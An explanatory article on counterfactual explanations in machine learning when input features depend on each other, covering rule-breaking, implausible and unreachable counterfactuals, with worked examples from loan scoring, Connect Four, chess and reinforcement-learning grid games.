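# Counterfactual explanations when input features depend on each other or must obey rules

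## What a counterfactual explanation is and why dependent features cause trouble

In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation, or counterfactual, is a changed version of an input that receives a different, chosen output from a model. The original input is called the factual. The input is usually a row in a table whose columns are features of a person or thing, such as income, age and debts. In the standard example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the bank tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. She learns something about the decision without seeing the model, which may have millions of parameters and which the bank may want to keep secret.

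The example comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), the paper that most later methods build on. Its definition of a counterfactual requires that only the named variables change, but real features seldom change alone. Someone whose income rises by half has probably changed jobs or worked some years longer, and the bank's model may use both job and years worked as inputs.

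### The search for the closest counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues treat the search for a counterfactual as an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the factual, *x'* the candidate counterfactual, *y'* the desired output and *f* the trained model, whose weights *w* stay fixed. The first term is the prediction loss, which is proportional to the square of the difference between the model's output and *y'*. The second term, *d*, is the distance between candidate and factual. The number λ sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. When λ is small, the candidate with the lowest total stays near the factual and keeps the wrong output. As λ grows, the candidate moves away from the factual to bring the output closer to *y'*. In practice one solves for *x'*, raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough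 to the target. Because this search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result. Some later papers weight the distance instead of the loss, which reverses the effect of raising the weight but keeps the same trade-off.

For the distance they suggest a sum over the features:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

MAD is the median absolute deviation. For income, it is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income in the data set. Dividing by it puts pounds and years on a common scale and makes a change count for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

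This formula does not link one feature to another. The distance has a separate term for each feature, so changing income adds the same amount to the distance whatever happens to age. The model combines the features, but only to compute an output, and it will compute one for any row of numbers, even one that could not describe a real person.

The paper's own trials show the consequences. One model predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and the search looked for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance, the search returned values of 0.3, 0.9 or −1.0 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. Forcing race to be 0 or 1 fixed this, but the counterfactuals then changed one student's grade-point average from 3.7 to −1.6 and another's from 2.7 to 8.4. Rescaling each feature by its spread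 brought the grade-point averages back to between 2.6 and 3.5. These fixes all treat each feature separately, so they cannot rule out pairs of values that are sensible individually but never occur together.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call their assumption that variables are independent "naive". They argue that counterfactuals can be useful without accurate causal models, which are hard to build and harder to explain to a lay person. Their example is the links between number of pregnancies, age and body-mass index. They also mention that one could vary income together with career to keep the result realistic, but users have to do this themselves because the formula does not.

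### What can be right or wrong with a counterfactual

Researchers have many terms for the qualities of a counterfactual and use some of them loosely. The following terms matter most when features depend on each other.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model really gives the desired output for the counterfactual | At £45,000 the model does approve the loan |
| Proximity | How close the counterfactual is to the factual under a stated distance | £45,000 is closer to £30,000 than £60,000 is |
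| Sparsity | How few features differ between the two | Changing income alone is sparser than changing income and debt |
| Possible | Breaks no hard rule of the domain | A ten-year-old with 20 years of employment is not possible |
| Plausible | Lies where real data lie, as estimated from a data set | A 19-year-old with £2 million in savings is possible but not plausible |
| Reachable | Allowed steps lead to it from the factual | An applicant aged 40 cannot become 30, though many applicants are 30 |
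| Data manifold | The thin region of the input space that real inputs occupy | Photographs lie on it; grids of random pixels lie off it |

Validity concerns only the model's output, so an impossible input can be valid. "Feasible" covers possible, plausible and reachable, and much confusion comes from treating those three as one. A diagram in *FACE* by Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) shows the difference between plausible and reachable, using several valid counterfactuals for one factual. The closest lies in a region with hardly any data. Another lies among plenty of data, but no well-populated path connects it to the factual. The preferred one is farther away still, but the path to it runs through real cases the whole way.

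Of these qualities, plausibility is the one researchers agree least on how to measure. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, found no common understanding of closeness to the data manifold. Some methods measure the distance to the nearest recorded case, others the density of data along a path, and others closeness to a learned model of the data. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark, scores validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility, which it defines as likelihood under an estimated density. A counterfactual can score well on such a measure even if it breaks a rule or no path leads to it from the original case.

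### An example with two features

Suppose a lender records two things about each applicant, monthly income and the total credit limit on their cards. Card companies set limits by income, so in the lender's records the credit limit is always within £200 of monthly income, and the correlation between the two is about 0.99. On a chart of credit limit against income, the applicants form a narrow diagonal band, which is the data manifold, and the rest of the chart is empty. Each feature has a median absolute deviation of £500.

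The lender's model has a linear boundary. It approves an application when twice the income plus the credit limit is at least £9,100. An applicant with an income of £2,500 and a limit of £2,500 scores £7,500, so the model refuses her.

| | Income | Credit limit | Score | Gap between the two | Distance from factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | £2,500 | £2,500 | £7,500 | £0 | 0 |
| Closest counterfactual | £3,300 | £2,500 | £9,100 | £800 | 1.6 |
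| Data-supported counterfactual | £3,100 | £2,900 | £9,100 | £200 | 2.0 |

An extra pound of income adds two points to the score and an extra pound of credit limit adds one, but both add the same amount to the distance. The search therefore changes only income, raising it by £800, which gives a distance of 800 ÷ 500 = 1.6. The result is valid and sparse, but it falls in the empty part of the chart, with a gap four times as wide as any in the records.

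Within the band, the nearest valid point has an income of £3,100 and a limit of £2,900, at a distance of (600 + 400) ÷ 500 = 2.0. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, define this type of counterfactual as the closest valid input to which the data distribution gives a probability above zero. It can never be nearer than the closest counterfactual found without this restriction. Other definitions require a minimum density, which also keeps the search away from the sparse edges of the data.

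The farther counterfactual requires a smaller raise, £600 instead of £800. If the card companies lift the applicant's limit as her income grows, the closest counterfactual overstates the raise she needs. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a credit model that uses income and length of employment, where an explanation can either overstate or understate the income needed. An applicant who waits for a raise also gains months of employment, so a smaller raise than the explanation specifies may be enough. If she moves to a better-paid job, her length of employment drops, and the specified income may no longer get her the credit.

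One could try to repair the distance instead of restricting the search. The Mahalanobis distance, one of several that *FOCUS* (2019) uses to explain models built from many decision trees, brings in the covariance matrix *C* of the features:

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}C^{-1}(x-x')}$$

Suppose the standard deviation is £750 for income and £100 for the gap between limit and income, and the gap does not vary with income. The counterfactual in the empty region is then at a distance of 8.1 and the one in the band at 2.2, so the order reverses and the one in the band is closer. This distance penalises odd combinations but does not rule any out, and its covariance matrix captures only linear relations.

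### Understanding a model and advising a person

Whether £800 or £600 is the better answer depends on what the person asking wants to know. Pawelczyk and colleagues separate two purposes that the literature tends to mention together. A counterfactual can help someone understand the model's decision boundary near a given case, or it can recommend to a person what to change.

The closest counterfactual in the example is accurate as a description of the model's boundary. The model does switch at £3,300 and £2,500, which shows how much income matters when the limit stays fixed. A counterfactual that nobody could act on may be the most revealing. In the law-school trial, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed their race to white, while those for the white students left race unchanged. This is absurd as advice but good evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. Wachter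 and colleagues also mention checking a file for mistakes. It is reasonable to assume independent features there, because a clerk who mistypes an applicant's income does not also change their age.

A model has little to learn from where there are no data. Poyiadzi and colleagues note that classifiers tend to be less reliable in sparsely populated regions, especially near a decision boundary. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, add that the closest counterfactuals may look like adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip the model's output. Such an explanation is true of the model, but it describes behaviour on inputs that may never occur in practice. A developer looking for faults may still want to know about that behaviour, though an applicant probably does not.

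A counterfactual meant as advice must also be possible, and the person must be able to reach it from her current situation. In an example from Poyiadzi and colleagues, telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double her salary is of little use if she must first gain skills. Artelt and Hammer (2021), in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations*, observe that giving someone a list of differences between factual and counterfactual assumes that she can make each change independently of the others. If two features are anti-correlated, she may be unable to raise both.

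The problem also matters legally. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment on automated credit scoring, the EU Court of Justice said that a national court may find an explanation sufficiently clear if it states how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation can mislead if the different data could not occur together.

### Four kinds of dependence

Four kinds of dependence spoil counterfactuals: hard rules, the order of steps, cause and effect, and statistical correlation. Each requires different knowledge, and a method that handles one may not help with the others.

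A hard rule excludes a combination of values outright. In the board game Connect Four, for example, a disc cannot hang above an empty cell. Anyone can check a counterfactual against such a rule without knowing how the counterfactual was produced. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) ran this check on four tabular data sets, using rules such as "nobody under 17 holds a doctorate". Between 55.9% and 100% of the counterfactuals from DiCE, a well-known method that produces several varied counterfactuals at once, broke at least one rule, depending on the data set.

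Those figures need some care because the researchers had software mine many of the rules from the data, and a mined rule may describe the records more than the world. One rule in their worked example bars Manhattan homes with more than four bedrooms, which reflects the listings rather than a limit on what can be built. But they wrote the single-record rules for the Adult census data by hand from domain knowledge, and DiCE broke an average of 0.8 of those rules per counterfactual.

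They also tested four methods that try to keep counterfactuals realistic, two of which learn a model of the data distribution. In a small trial on ten people from the Adult data, every properly formed counterfactual from all four methods broke at least one rule, and the methods averaged between 3.5 and 4.1 broken rules per counterfactual. A counterfactual can therefore resemble the data and still break rules that the data obey.

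A counterfactual may break no rule on its own and still be out of reach, because the steps leading to it would have to happen in an order that the domain forbids, or because some step cannot be undone. Detecting this requires the starting point, a list of permitted moves, and sometimes the whole history.

Causal relationships between features have a direction. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) give the example of an applicant who earns a new degree and is necessarily older when she finishes. Getting older does not by itself give her a degree. A counterfactual that adds the degree but keeps her age the same describes a change she cannot make, even if the records include many graduates of her current age.

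Correlation is the easiest dependence to build into a method because it has no direction and one can estimate it from a table without knowing anything about the domain. Artelt and Hammer use a correlation matrix to spread each change over the related features, but they warn that correlation need not mean cause. In the invented lender's records, for example, incomes and credit limits are correlated, but that doesn't establish that raising an applicant's credit limit would raise her income.

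## Connect Four: changes that gravity and turn order forbid

Hard rules are the easiest of the four kinds of dependence to check, and Connect Four has few enough rules to work through by hand. Two players, here red and yellow, take turns dropping discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows. Each disc falls to the lowest empty cell of its column and stays there. The winner is the first player to get four discs in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally.

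A table of positions usually has 42 features, one for each cell. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Connect-4* (1995), a public data set for training classifiers, has 67,557 positions in this form. These are all the legal positions after eight moves in which neither player has won and the next move is not forced. Each is labeled with the result of perfect play. In SCI2S's *Connect-4 data set*, a copy of the same records, each cell is x for the first player, o for the second or b for blank.

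Each of the 42 cells can take three values, so there are 3⁴², or about 1.1 × 10²⁰, possible rows. Most describe boards with discs in mid-air. A column of six cells has only 127 fillings without a gap under a disc, so gravity alone reduces the total to 127⁷, or about 5.3 × 10¹⁴, which is roughly one row in 205,000.

### One board and its 84 neighbours

An example position has 14 discs, two in each column and seven of each colour. Red started, so it is red's turn. Columns are labelled a to g, and rows are numbered 1 to 6 from the bottom. Rows 3 to 6 are empty.

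| Row | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yellow | red | yellow | red | yellow | red | yellow |
| 1 | red | yellow | red | yellow | red | yellow | red |

The players could have reached this position by playing in columns a, b, b, a, then c, d, d, c, then e, f, f, e, and finally twice in g.

Each cell could hold either of two other values, so there are 84 ways to change exactly one cell.

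| Change to one cell | All | Obey gravity | Discs of each colour afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour a disc | 14 | 14 | 8 and 6 |
| Remove a disc | 14 | 7 | 7 and 6 |
| Add a disc | 56 | 14 | 8 and 7 |
| Total | 84 | 35 | |

Because of gravity, a disc can be removed only from the top of a column and added only in row 3. Gravity doesn't restrict colour, so all 14 recolourings are allowed. That leaves 35 changes, all of which make the numbers of discs of each colour unequal. Since red started, those numbers must be equal when red is to move. Therefore, no counterfactual one cell away from this board is possible while red stays to move, whatever the model.

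The 42 features do not include whose turn it is, so one has to infer it from the number of discs. If the turn may change, 11 of the 84 boards become possible: seven with an extra red disc on top of a column and four with a yellow top disc missing. But the extra red disc is red's next move, so a counterfactual that adds it describes what red could do now rather than how the present position would have had to differ.

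Every position in the UCI data has four discs of each colour, so no two records differ in only one cell. Even a method that returns a recorded position as its counterfactual therefore has to change at least two cells.

### The smallest possible changes

There are 3,444 ways to change two cells of the example board. Only 166 of them obey gravity and keep the colours equal.

| Change to two cells | Number |
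|---|---|
| Swap the colours of a red and a yellow disc | 49 |
| Add one red and one yellow disc | 56 |
| Remove one red and one yellow disc | 19 |
| Move a top disc to the top of another column | 42 |

The number of removals depends on how the colours are arranged, but the other three numbers would be the same for any board with two discs in each column and seven of each colour. All 166 boards are possible, because none has four in a row and each can be reached by alternating moves.

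Some of these changes are possible but implausible if judged by how well they match recorded data. Adding or removing a pair of discs is legal, but it would turn an eight-disc position in the UCI data set into one with ten or six discs, and the data set contains no such positions.

Other boards obey gravity and have equal numbers of red and yellow discs, but still cannot arise in play. Suppose that only columns a, c and e hold discs, each with a yellow disc at the bottom and a red one on top. No disc hangs in the air, each colour has three discs and nobody has won. But if red starts, the first disc must be a red one at the bottom of a column, and here all the bottom discs are yellow. A board with a red disc at the bottom can also be impossible. If the only discs are two red ones below two yellow ones in a single column, red must have moved twice in a row.

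A program can check a board for gaps, disc counts and lines of four directly. To check the order of play, it has to search for a possible history by removing top discs, alternately yellow and red, and backtracking whenever it gets stuck. If it empties the board, the removals in reverse order form a legal game, provided that nobody had won before the last move.

### Two searches on the same board

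Comparing a search that ignores the rules with one that checks them requires a model. The simple one invented for this example weights each cell by the number of possible lines of four that pass through it.

| Rows | a | b | c | d | e | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 and 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 and 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

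The score is the total weight of the red discs minus that of the yellow discs, and the model predicts a win for red if the score is at least 9. On the example board, the red discs weigh 38 in total and the yellow discs 39, so the score is −1 and the model predicts no win. A counterfactual has to raise the score by at least 10.

A search that changes one feature at a time tries all 84 neighbours and finds ten that are valid.

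| Valid one-cell change | Score | Why it is not possible with red to move |
|---|---|---|
| Red disc in c4, d4, e4 or d5 | 9 to 12 | The disc hangs in the air, and red has an extra disc |
| Red disc in c3, d3 or e3 | 10 to 12 | Red has an extra disc |
| Yellow disc in d1, c2 or e2 turns red | 13 to 15 | Eight red discs against six yellow |

If distance is the number of changed cells, all ten tie for closest. A red disc in d4, above an empty cell, gets the same score as one in d3.

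An exact search would not help. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) formalise a type of counterfactual that lists every nearest input with a different output, joined by "or", where distance is the number of features changed. For the example board, that list would contain the ten changes in the table. It would describe the model's behaviour around this position completely and correctly, but none of the resulting boards could occur with red to move. The definition covers every combination of feature values, and the paper refers to separate work for constraints from the domain.

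A search with a rule checker goes through the boards in order of distance and discards those that break a rule before running the model on the rest. It rejects all 84 boards at distance one. At distance two it keeps the 166 possible boards, and four of these are valid. In all four, a yellow disc in c2 or e2 turns red and a red disc in a bottom corner, a1 or g1, turns yellow. Each swap raises the score by 10. No other kind of two-cell change is enough, because adding two discs raises the score by at most 8, moving one by at most 7 and removing two by at most 3.

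The rule-checked answer changes one more cell than the one-cell answers, but it gives a person learning the game a position that she could meet in play, although she couldn't reach it from the current board. She can also learn from it to weigh a better-placed red disc against what yellow gets in exchange, which the one-cell answers leave out. A developer may learn more from the disc in d4, because it shows that the model gives full credit to a disc with nothing under it.

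### Putting the rules inside the search

The formula of Wachter and colleagues has no place for a hard rule. If *C* is the set of possible inputs, the search with a rule checker solves a different problem:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\;\text{ and }\;x'\in C$$

The search has to take *C* into account while it runs. It would be easiest to run an ordinary search and then remove the results that break a rule, but on the example board this would remove all ten counterfactuals.

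Checking every board in order of distance works for one or two changed cells but soon becomes impractical, because there are about 92,000 ways to change three. Asael and colleagues instead alternate between two steps. First, the counterfactual generator DiCE proposes changes while ignoring the rules. Then a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions, replaces each proposal with the nearest row that breaks no rule. If the model still gives the desired output for the repaired row, the method keeps it. Otherwise, the method repeats both steps starting from the repaired row.

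Connect Four shows why one round of repair may not be enough. Suppose the proposal is a red disc in d4. Two possible boards differ from it by one cell: the original board, and one with a yellow disc in d3 supporting the red disc. Because d3 and d4 have the same weight, both boards score −1, so repairing the proposal to either one undoes the counterfactual.

The same thing happens in an example that Asael and colleagues take from New York property listings. The model values a one-bedroom, one-bathroom Manhattan condo of 679 square feet at under a million dollars, and DiCE proposes enlarging it to 1,750 square feet. Under one of their rules, a home with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type must be at least as large. The listings include a three-bedroom, two-bathroom condo of only 704 square feet, so the solver shrinks the proposal to 704, and the predicted value falls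 back below a million. Another round produces a home of 1,568 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. This is an odd home, but the rule checker allows it because it can exclude only what someone has written down or a program has mined from the data.

Over four data sets, their method's counterfactuals broke no rules. Compared with DiCE, the average distance from the factual rose by less than 10% on two data sets and by up to about 31% on a third. On the New York listings it fell by 36–45%. Adding rules can never bring the closest counterfactual nearer, so the fall must come from DiCE, whose approximate search for varied counterfactuals had gone farther than necessary. The rules also add computing time, because checking whether any row satisfies a given set of them can be computationally hard. On the largest rule set, a plain use of the solver took more than five hours, which the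 researchers cut to about five minutes by reusing earlier work and skipping irrelevant records.

Another way to handle hard rules is to treat the model as having no output outside *C*. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, do this for a different kind of explanation, the sufficient reason. This is a set of feature values, none of which can be dropped, that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. If the rules exclude some inputs, the guarantee has fewer cases to cover, so the reason can be shorter. For example, if a university lets students take artificial intelligence only after probability, a reason that includes having taken artificial intelligence need not also include having taken probability.

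One of their tests used noughts and crosses, the closest published case to the Connect Four example. They trained a decision tree to recognise final boards that X had won and looked for all the sufficient reasons behind one such prediction. They found 8 without rules, 11 with the rule that no cell holds both an X and an O, and 46 with the rule that X starts and the players alternate. One of the new reasons was that O holds the bottom-right corner while the centre and the cells above and to the left of that corner are blank. This guarantees a win for X, because O can't have won and a board with blank cells can't be a draw. To complete a line, O would need three marks besides the one in the corner. X would then have at least four marks as well, but only six cells can hold marks.

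Gorji and Rubin's only rule for turn order is that X must have as many marks as O or one more. This is enough in noughts and crosses because a player can fill any blank cell on any turn, so alternating moves can produce any board that satisfies the rule, leaving aside boards where play continued after a win. In Connect Four, the discs in each column must have been played from bottom to top, so a rule about the number of discs captures only part of the turn order.

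### Connect Four in research on explanations

No one seems to have published a test of counterfactual generators on Connect Four, although the UCI data would make one easy to set up. Researchers have used the game for other kinds of explanation. *State2Explanation* (2023) justifies a move by a concept from the game, such as blocking the opponent's win. In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (2025), Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues explained a player's moves with a decision tree built from small evolved programs, each of which recognises a pattern on the board. The tree needed 21 patterns for noughts and crosses but 379 for Connect Four, and the Connect Four explanations were too large to understand. The method had no access to the rules of the game, and the researchers suggest including them as one of three improvements.

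The most detailed study concerns attribution, which scores each part of an input for its contribution to the output. Many attribution methods alter parts of the input and observe how the output changes, so they too depend on how a model behaves on inputs that may be impossible. To address this, Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model on boards that hid the colours of some discs but still showed which cells were occupied. A player who sees only some of the colours can still tell where a disc may go, so it plays worse but still makes legal moves. The partly hidden board also remains possible, because it only leaves the hidden colours unspecified.

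They trained three neural networks by having each play against itself. One always saw every colour. The other two had a random share of the colours hidden each turn, up to half for one network and up to all for the other. The networks then played 1,000 games at each of three difficulty levels against a program that simulates many possible continuations before it moves.

| Colours hidden in training | Wins against 500 simulations | Against 1,000 | Against 2,000 | Best moves matched, of 41 |
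|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| Up to half | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| Up to all | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

The last column comes from a single game between two perfect players, so the tie at 39 means little. Training on partial boards did lower the win rates, but the researchers still could not beat the network that saw at least half the colours.

To test whether attribution picks the right discs, Wäldchen and colleagues collected 500 boards on which this network was at least 90% sure of a winning move. They counted the three discs that the move completes into a line of four as the correct answer. They first tested Shapley values, which average how much revealing a disc's colour changes the output over many orders of revealing them. When at least half the colours stayed visible, the three highest-scoring discs generally included two or more of the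 winning three on at least 75% of the boards. Several faster methods, which trace the output back through the network, did clearly better. The correct answer is partly an assumption, since a network can choose a winning move for some other reason. One method that searched for a small set of discs sufficient to produce the move often picked discs that suggested the right move for other reasons.

The researchers also had the attribution methods compete in pairs, with 1,000 games per pair. Each method chose half of the disc colours to show to the network, which then had to choose its move using only that information. Two of the fast methods, DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation, shared the top group with the method that searched for small sufficient sets. These tests measure how well a method finds the discs that matter in the present position, but not whether it can produce a different position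 that could occur in a game.

They chose Connect Four partly because a random arrangement of discs can still be a valid game, provided, as a footnote adds, that the two colours balance. But balance alone doesn't guarantee a valid position. The 14 discs on the example board can be coloured seven and seven in 3,432 ways, and 1,220 of these, or about 36%, contain a line of four, so the game would already be over and red could not be about to move.

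Training the network on partial boards was not enough to make its output on them meaningful. When more than half the colours were hidden, the network trained on every level of hiding chose moves essentially at random on many boards, and the Shapley values that relied on those outputs became less accurate. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect that boards with so little information often have no best move to learn, and that their training did too little to make the network spread its probabilities evenly when no move is best.

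## Chess and grid games: legal positions that cannot be reached

The rule-checked counterfactuals for the Connect Four board could occur in some game, but not later in the same game, because discs never change colour. Gajcin and Dusparic describe the same problem in chess in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*. They asked in what position moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be the best move. They used FACE, a method by Poyiadzi and colleagues that returns a recorded case connected to the factual by a path through well-populated data. The position it returned looks much like the original, but no sequence of legal moves leads to it from the original, so a player who wants to prepare the move to c8 can't use it.

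FACE's path doesn't solve the problem. Each step on it joins two similar positions, and two similar positions may be many moves apart.

### Why a small difference can take many moves

One simple way to measure the distance between two chess positions is to count the squares whose contents differ. This count is only weakly related to the number of moves needed to get from one position to the other.

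| Change | Squares that differ | Moves needed, counting both players' |
|---|---|---|
| White castles | 4 | 1 |
| A pawn goes forward one square | 2 | 1 |
| A pawn goes back one square | 2 | Impossible |
| Only the player to move changes | 0 | At least 5 |

The change in the last row takes at least five moves because both players have to move and then restore the position. One player can do this in two moves, by moving a piece out and back, while the other takes three. Pawns can't move backward, so a player may be able to get from one position to another but never back, even though the distance between the two positions is the same in both directions.

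*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) gives an example from Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Deleting the ball changes only a few pixels, but none of the player's actions can delete it.

### Searching over actions instead of positions

Their remedy, RACCER, explains the choices of a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which action to take in each state of a game. The rule it learns is called its policy. If a user asks why the agent did not shoot, for example, RACCER simulates play from the current state until it finds states in which the agent would shoot. Those states are reachable because the search uses only permitted actions, and the user can see which actions lead to them.

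The conference version of *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) scores each sequence of actions on three measures, each from 0 to 1. Despite the measures' names, lower scores are better.

| Measure | How RACCER computes it |
|---|---|
| Reachability | The number of actions in the sequence, rescaled |
| Fidelity | 1 minus the probability that the agent itself would choose all these actions |
| Stochastic certainty | 1 minus the share of simulated runs that end with the agent choosing the desired action |

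RACCER includes fidelity because a reachable state may still be untypical of the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent needs a key to open a door and prefers the blue key to the red one. A counterfactual in which it heads for the door with the red key could mislead a user about how the agent behaves. To measure fidelity, RACCER estimates the probability of each action from the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the total reward each action will bring, and multiplies these probabilities.

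In games with random events, the same sequence of actions may not always lead the agent to choose the desired action. For example, a tree may grow back while the agent is on its way, so the agent no longer shoots when it arrives. RACCER measures this stochastic certainty by replaying each sequence several times (ten in the published tests) and counting how often the agent ends up choosing the desired action.

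The loss is a weighted sum of the three measures:

$$L(x,A,a')=\alpha R(x,A)+\beta F(x,A)+\gamma S(x,A,a')$$

Here *x* is the current state, *A* is the sequence of actions and *a'* is the desired action. *R*, *F* and *S* are the three measures in table order, and the tests weight them equally.

As an invented example, suppose the limit is 20 actions and reachability is the number of actions divided by 20. One sequence has two actions, each of which the agent would choose with probability 0.5, and it succeeds in nine runs out of ten. Its loss is 0.1 + 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.95. Another has four actions, each with probability 0.9, and succeeds in seven runs out of ten. Its loss is 0.2 + 0.34 + 0.3 = 0.84, so RACCER ranks it higher although it is twice as long. Length still counts twice, because each extra action adds 0.05 to reachability and also lowers the probability that the agent would choose the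 whole sequence.

There are too many sequences to try them all, so RACCER builds a search tree. The current state is the root, and each branch is an action. In each round, the search walks down from the root to a state it has not yet expanded, tries every action there, scores the new states and updates the averages along the way back. At each state *n* on the way down, it takes the action with the highest value of

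$$V(n,a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n,a)}}$$

*V* is the average score of the states found so far by taking action *a*, with a lower loss giving a better score. *N(n)* is the number of visits to the state, and *N(n,a)* is the number of times the search chose *a* there. The second term is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, and the constant *C* sets the weight of this term. If an action can have several outcomes, the search samples them. After 300 rounds, RACCER discards every state in which the agent would not choose the desired action and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

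### Tests in two grid games

In the first game, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to shoot a dragon. It needs a clear line along a row or column, but trees and walls in the middle column can block the shot. The agent can walk around these obstacles or chop them down, but they may grow back or be rebuilt. In the second game, Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal, and a move on an icy square may leave it where it was.

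Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, which uses a neural network to translate a state in which the agent takes one action into a similar state in which it takes another. A second network is trained to distinguish translated states from real ones, which pushes the translations towards realism. Gajcin and Dusparic scored the reachability of GANterfactual-RL's results by searching for each one in a tree of up to 20 actions from the original state. They gave any result that was not in the tree the worst score, 1.

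| | Dragon game: RACCER | Dragon game: GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake: RACCER | Frozen Lake: GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% | 100% |
| Possible counterfactuals | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Valid counterfactuals | 100% | 58% | 100% | 46% |
| Reachability | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Fidelity | 0.79 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Stochastic certainty | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

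Much of RACCER's lead follows from its design, since it moves only by the game's rules, discards invalid results and minimises the last three measures directly. Its rival, GANterfactual-RL, was also made for images rather than small grids, as Gajcin and Dusparic point out. GANterfactual-RL's score in Frozen Lake is more informative. Every counterfactual there counted as possible, but the search found almost none of them within 20 actions. The check for possibility was weak, since it required only that the grid contain an agent and a goal.

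In the dragon game, RACCER found no counterfactual for 123 of 500 questions. In 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never take the action in question, such as moving left when the dragon is in the rightmost column. The other 43, or 8.6% of all the questions, were real failures. In Frozen Lake there were only 5 real failures in 400 questions. But for an agent given a tenth of the training, RACCER found counterfactuals for only 43.5% of the Frozen Lake questions.

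### What people learned from the counterfactuals

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people online for a study with the dragon game. After attention checks, 58 remained in the group that saw counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL and 63 in the group that saw RACCER's. Participants studied two agents in turn. For each agent, they saw ten states with the agent's action and two counterfactuals, one in which the agent would chop and one in which it would shoot. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states shown without explanations.

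The RACCER group predicted 76.19% of the actions correctly and the other group 70.94%. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to about one more correct answer in 20. Both groups saw explanations, so the study can't show how much either kind helped. The researchers also excluded impossible counterfactuals, so the study doesn't measure the harm those might do.

One of the two agents walked around walls to save costs, and the other chopped them down to save time. When asked which agent they would choose for a cheap or a fast result, the RACCER group picked the right one 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, but the difference was not significant. Participants rated RACCER's explanations as more useful, detailed and complete, but not as more trustworthy, reliable or actionable.

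The first version of the paper, from 2023, reported a much larger effect. Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with a genetic algorithm that searched for counterfactuals with similar features by repeatedly mixing and altering candidates and keeping the best. Of the 46 participants, those who saw RACCER's counterfactuals chose the agent's correct sequence of actions in 56.52% of cases, against 23.04% for those who saw the genetic algorithm's. Participants rated the two kinds of explanation about equally, so they did not notice that one helped them less. The tasks differed between the two studies, but the gap was 33 points in one and 5 in the other, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the comparison method.

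### The chess test that the later version dropped

The 2023 version also tested RACCER on chess, with the engine Stockfish as the model to explain. Gajcin and Dusparic collected 63 positions by hand in which a player could carry out a simple attack in several steps. They took the last step as the desired action, so that a counterfactual would show how to prepare for it. This version measured cost instead of fidelity. For example, if sacrificing either a pawn or a queen would win a piece, RACCER should recommend sacrificing the pawn.

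The genetic algorithm again served as a comparison. Its loss favored positions close to the original, and a filter built on chess software removed illegal ones. Its counterfactuals were the closest of any method, with an average distance of 0.06 against about 0.25 for RACCER. But it produced them by adding, removing or replacing pieces in ways the rules forbid, so a player couldn't reach them in the allowed number of steps. A filter for legal positions can't prevent this, because it checks each position but not the moves that lead to it.

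The chess test also limited the search to one action, while the grid games in the conference version allowed 20. RACCER treats the opponent's replies as chance events, which suits trees that grow back at random better than an opponent trying to stop the attack. If the simulated replies are weaker than a real opponent's, the method will overstate how often an attack works. The conference version replaced chess with Frozen Lake, so the fidelity measure remains untested on chess.

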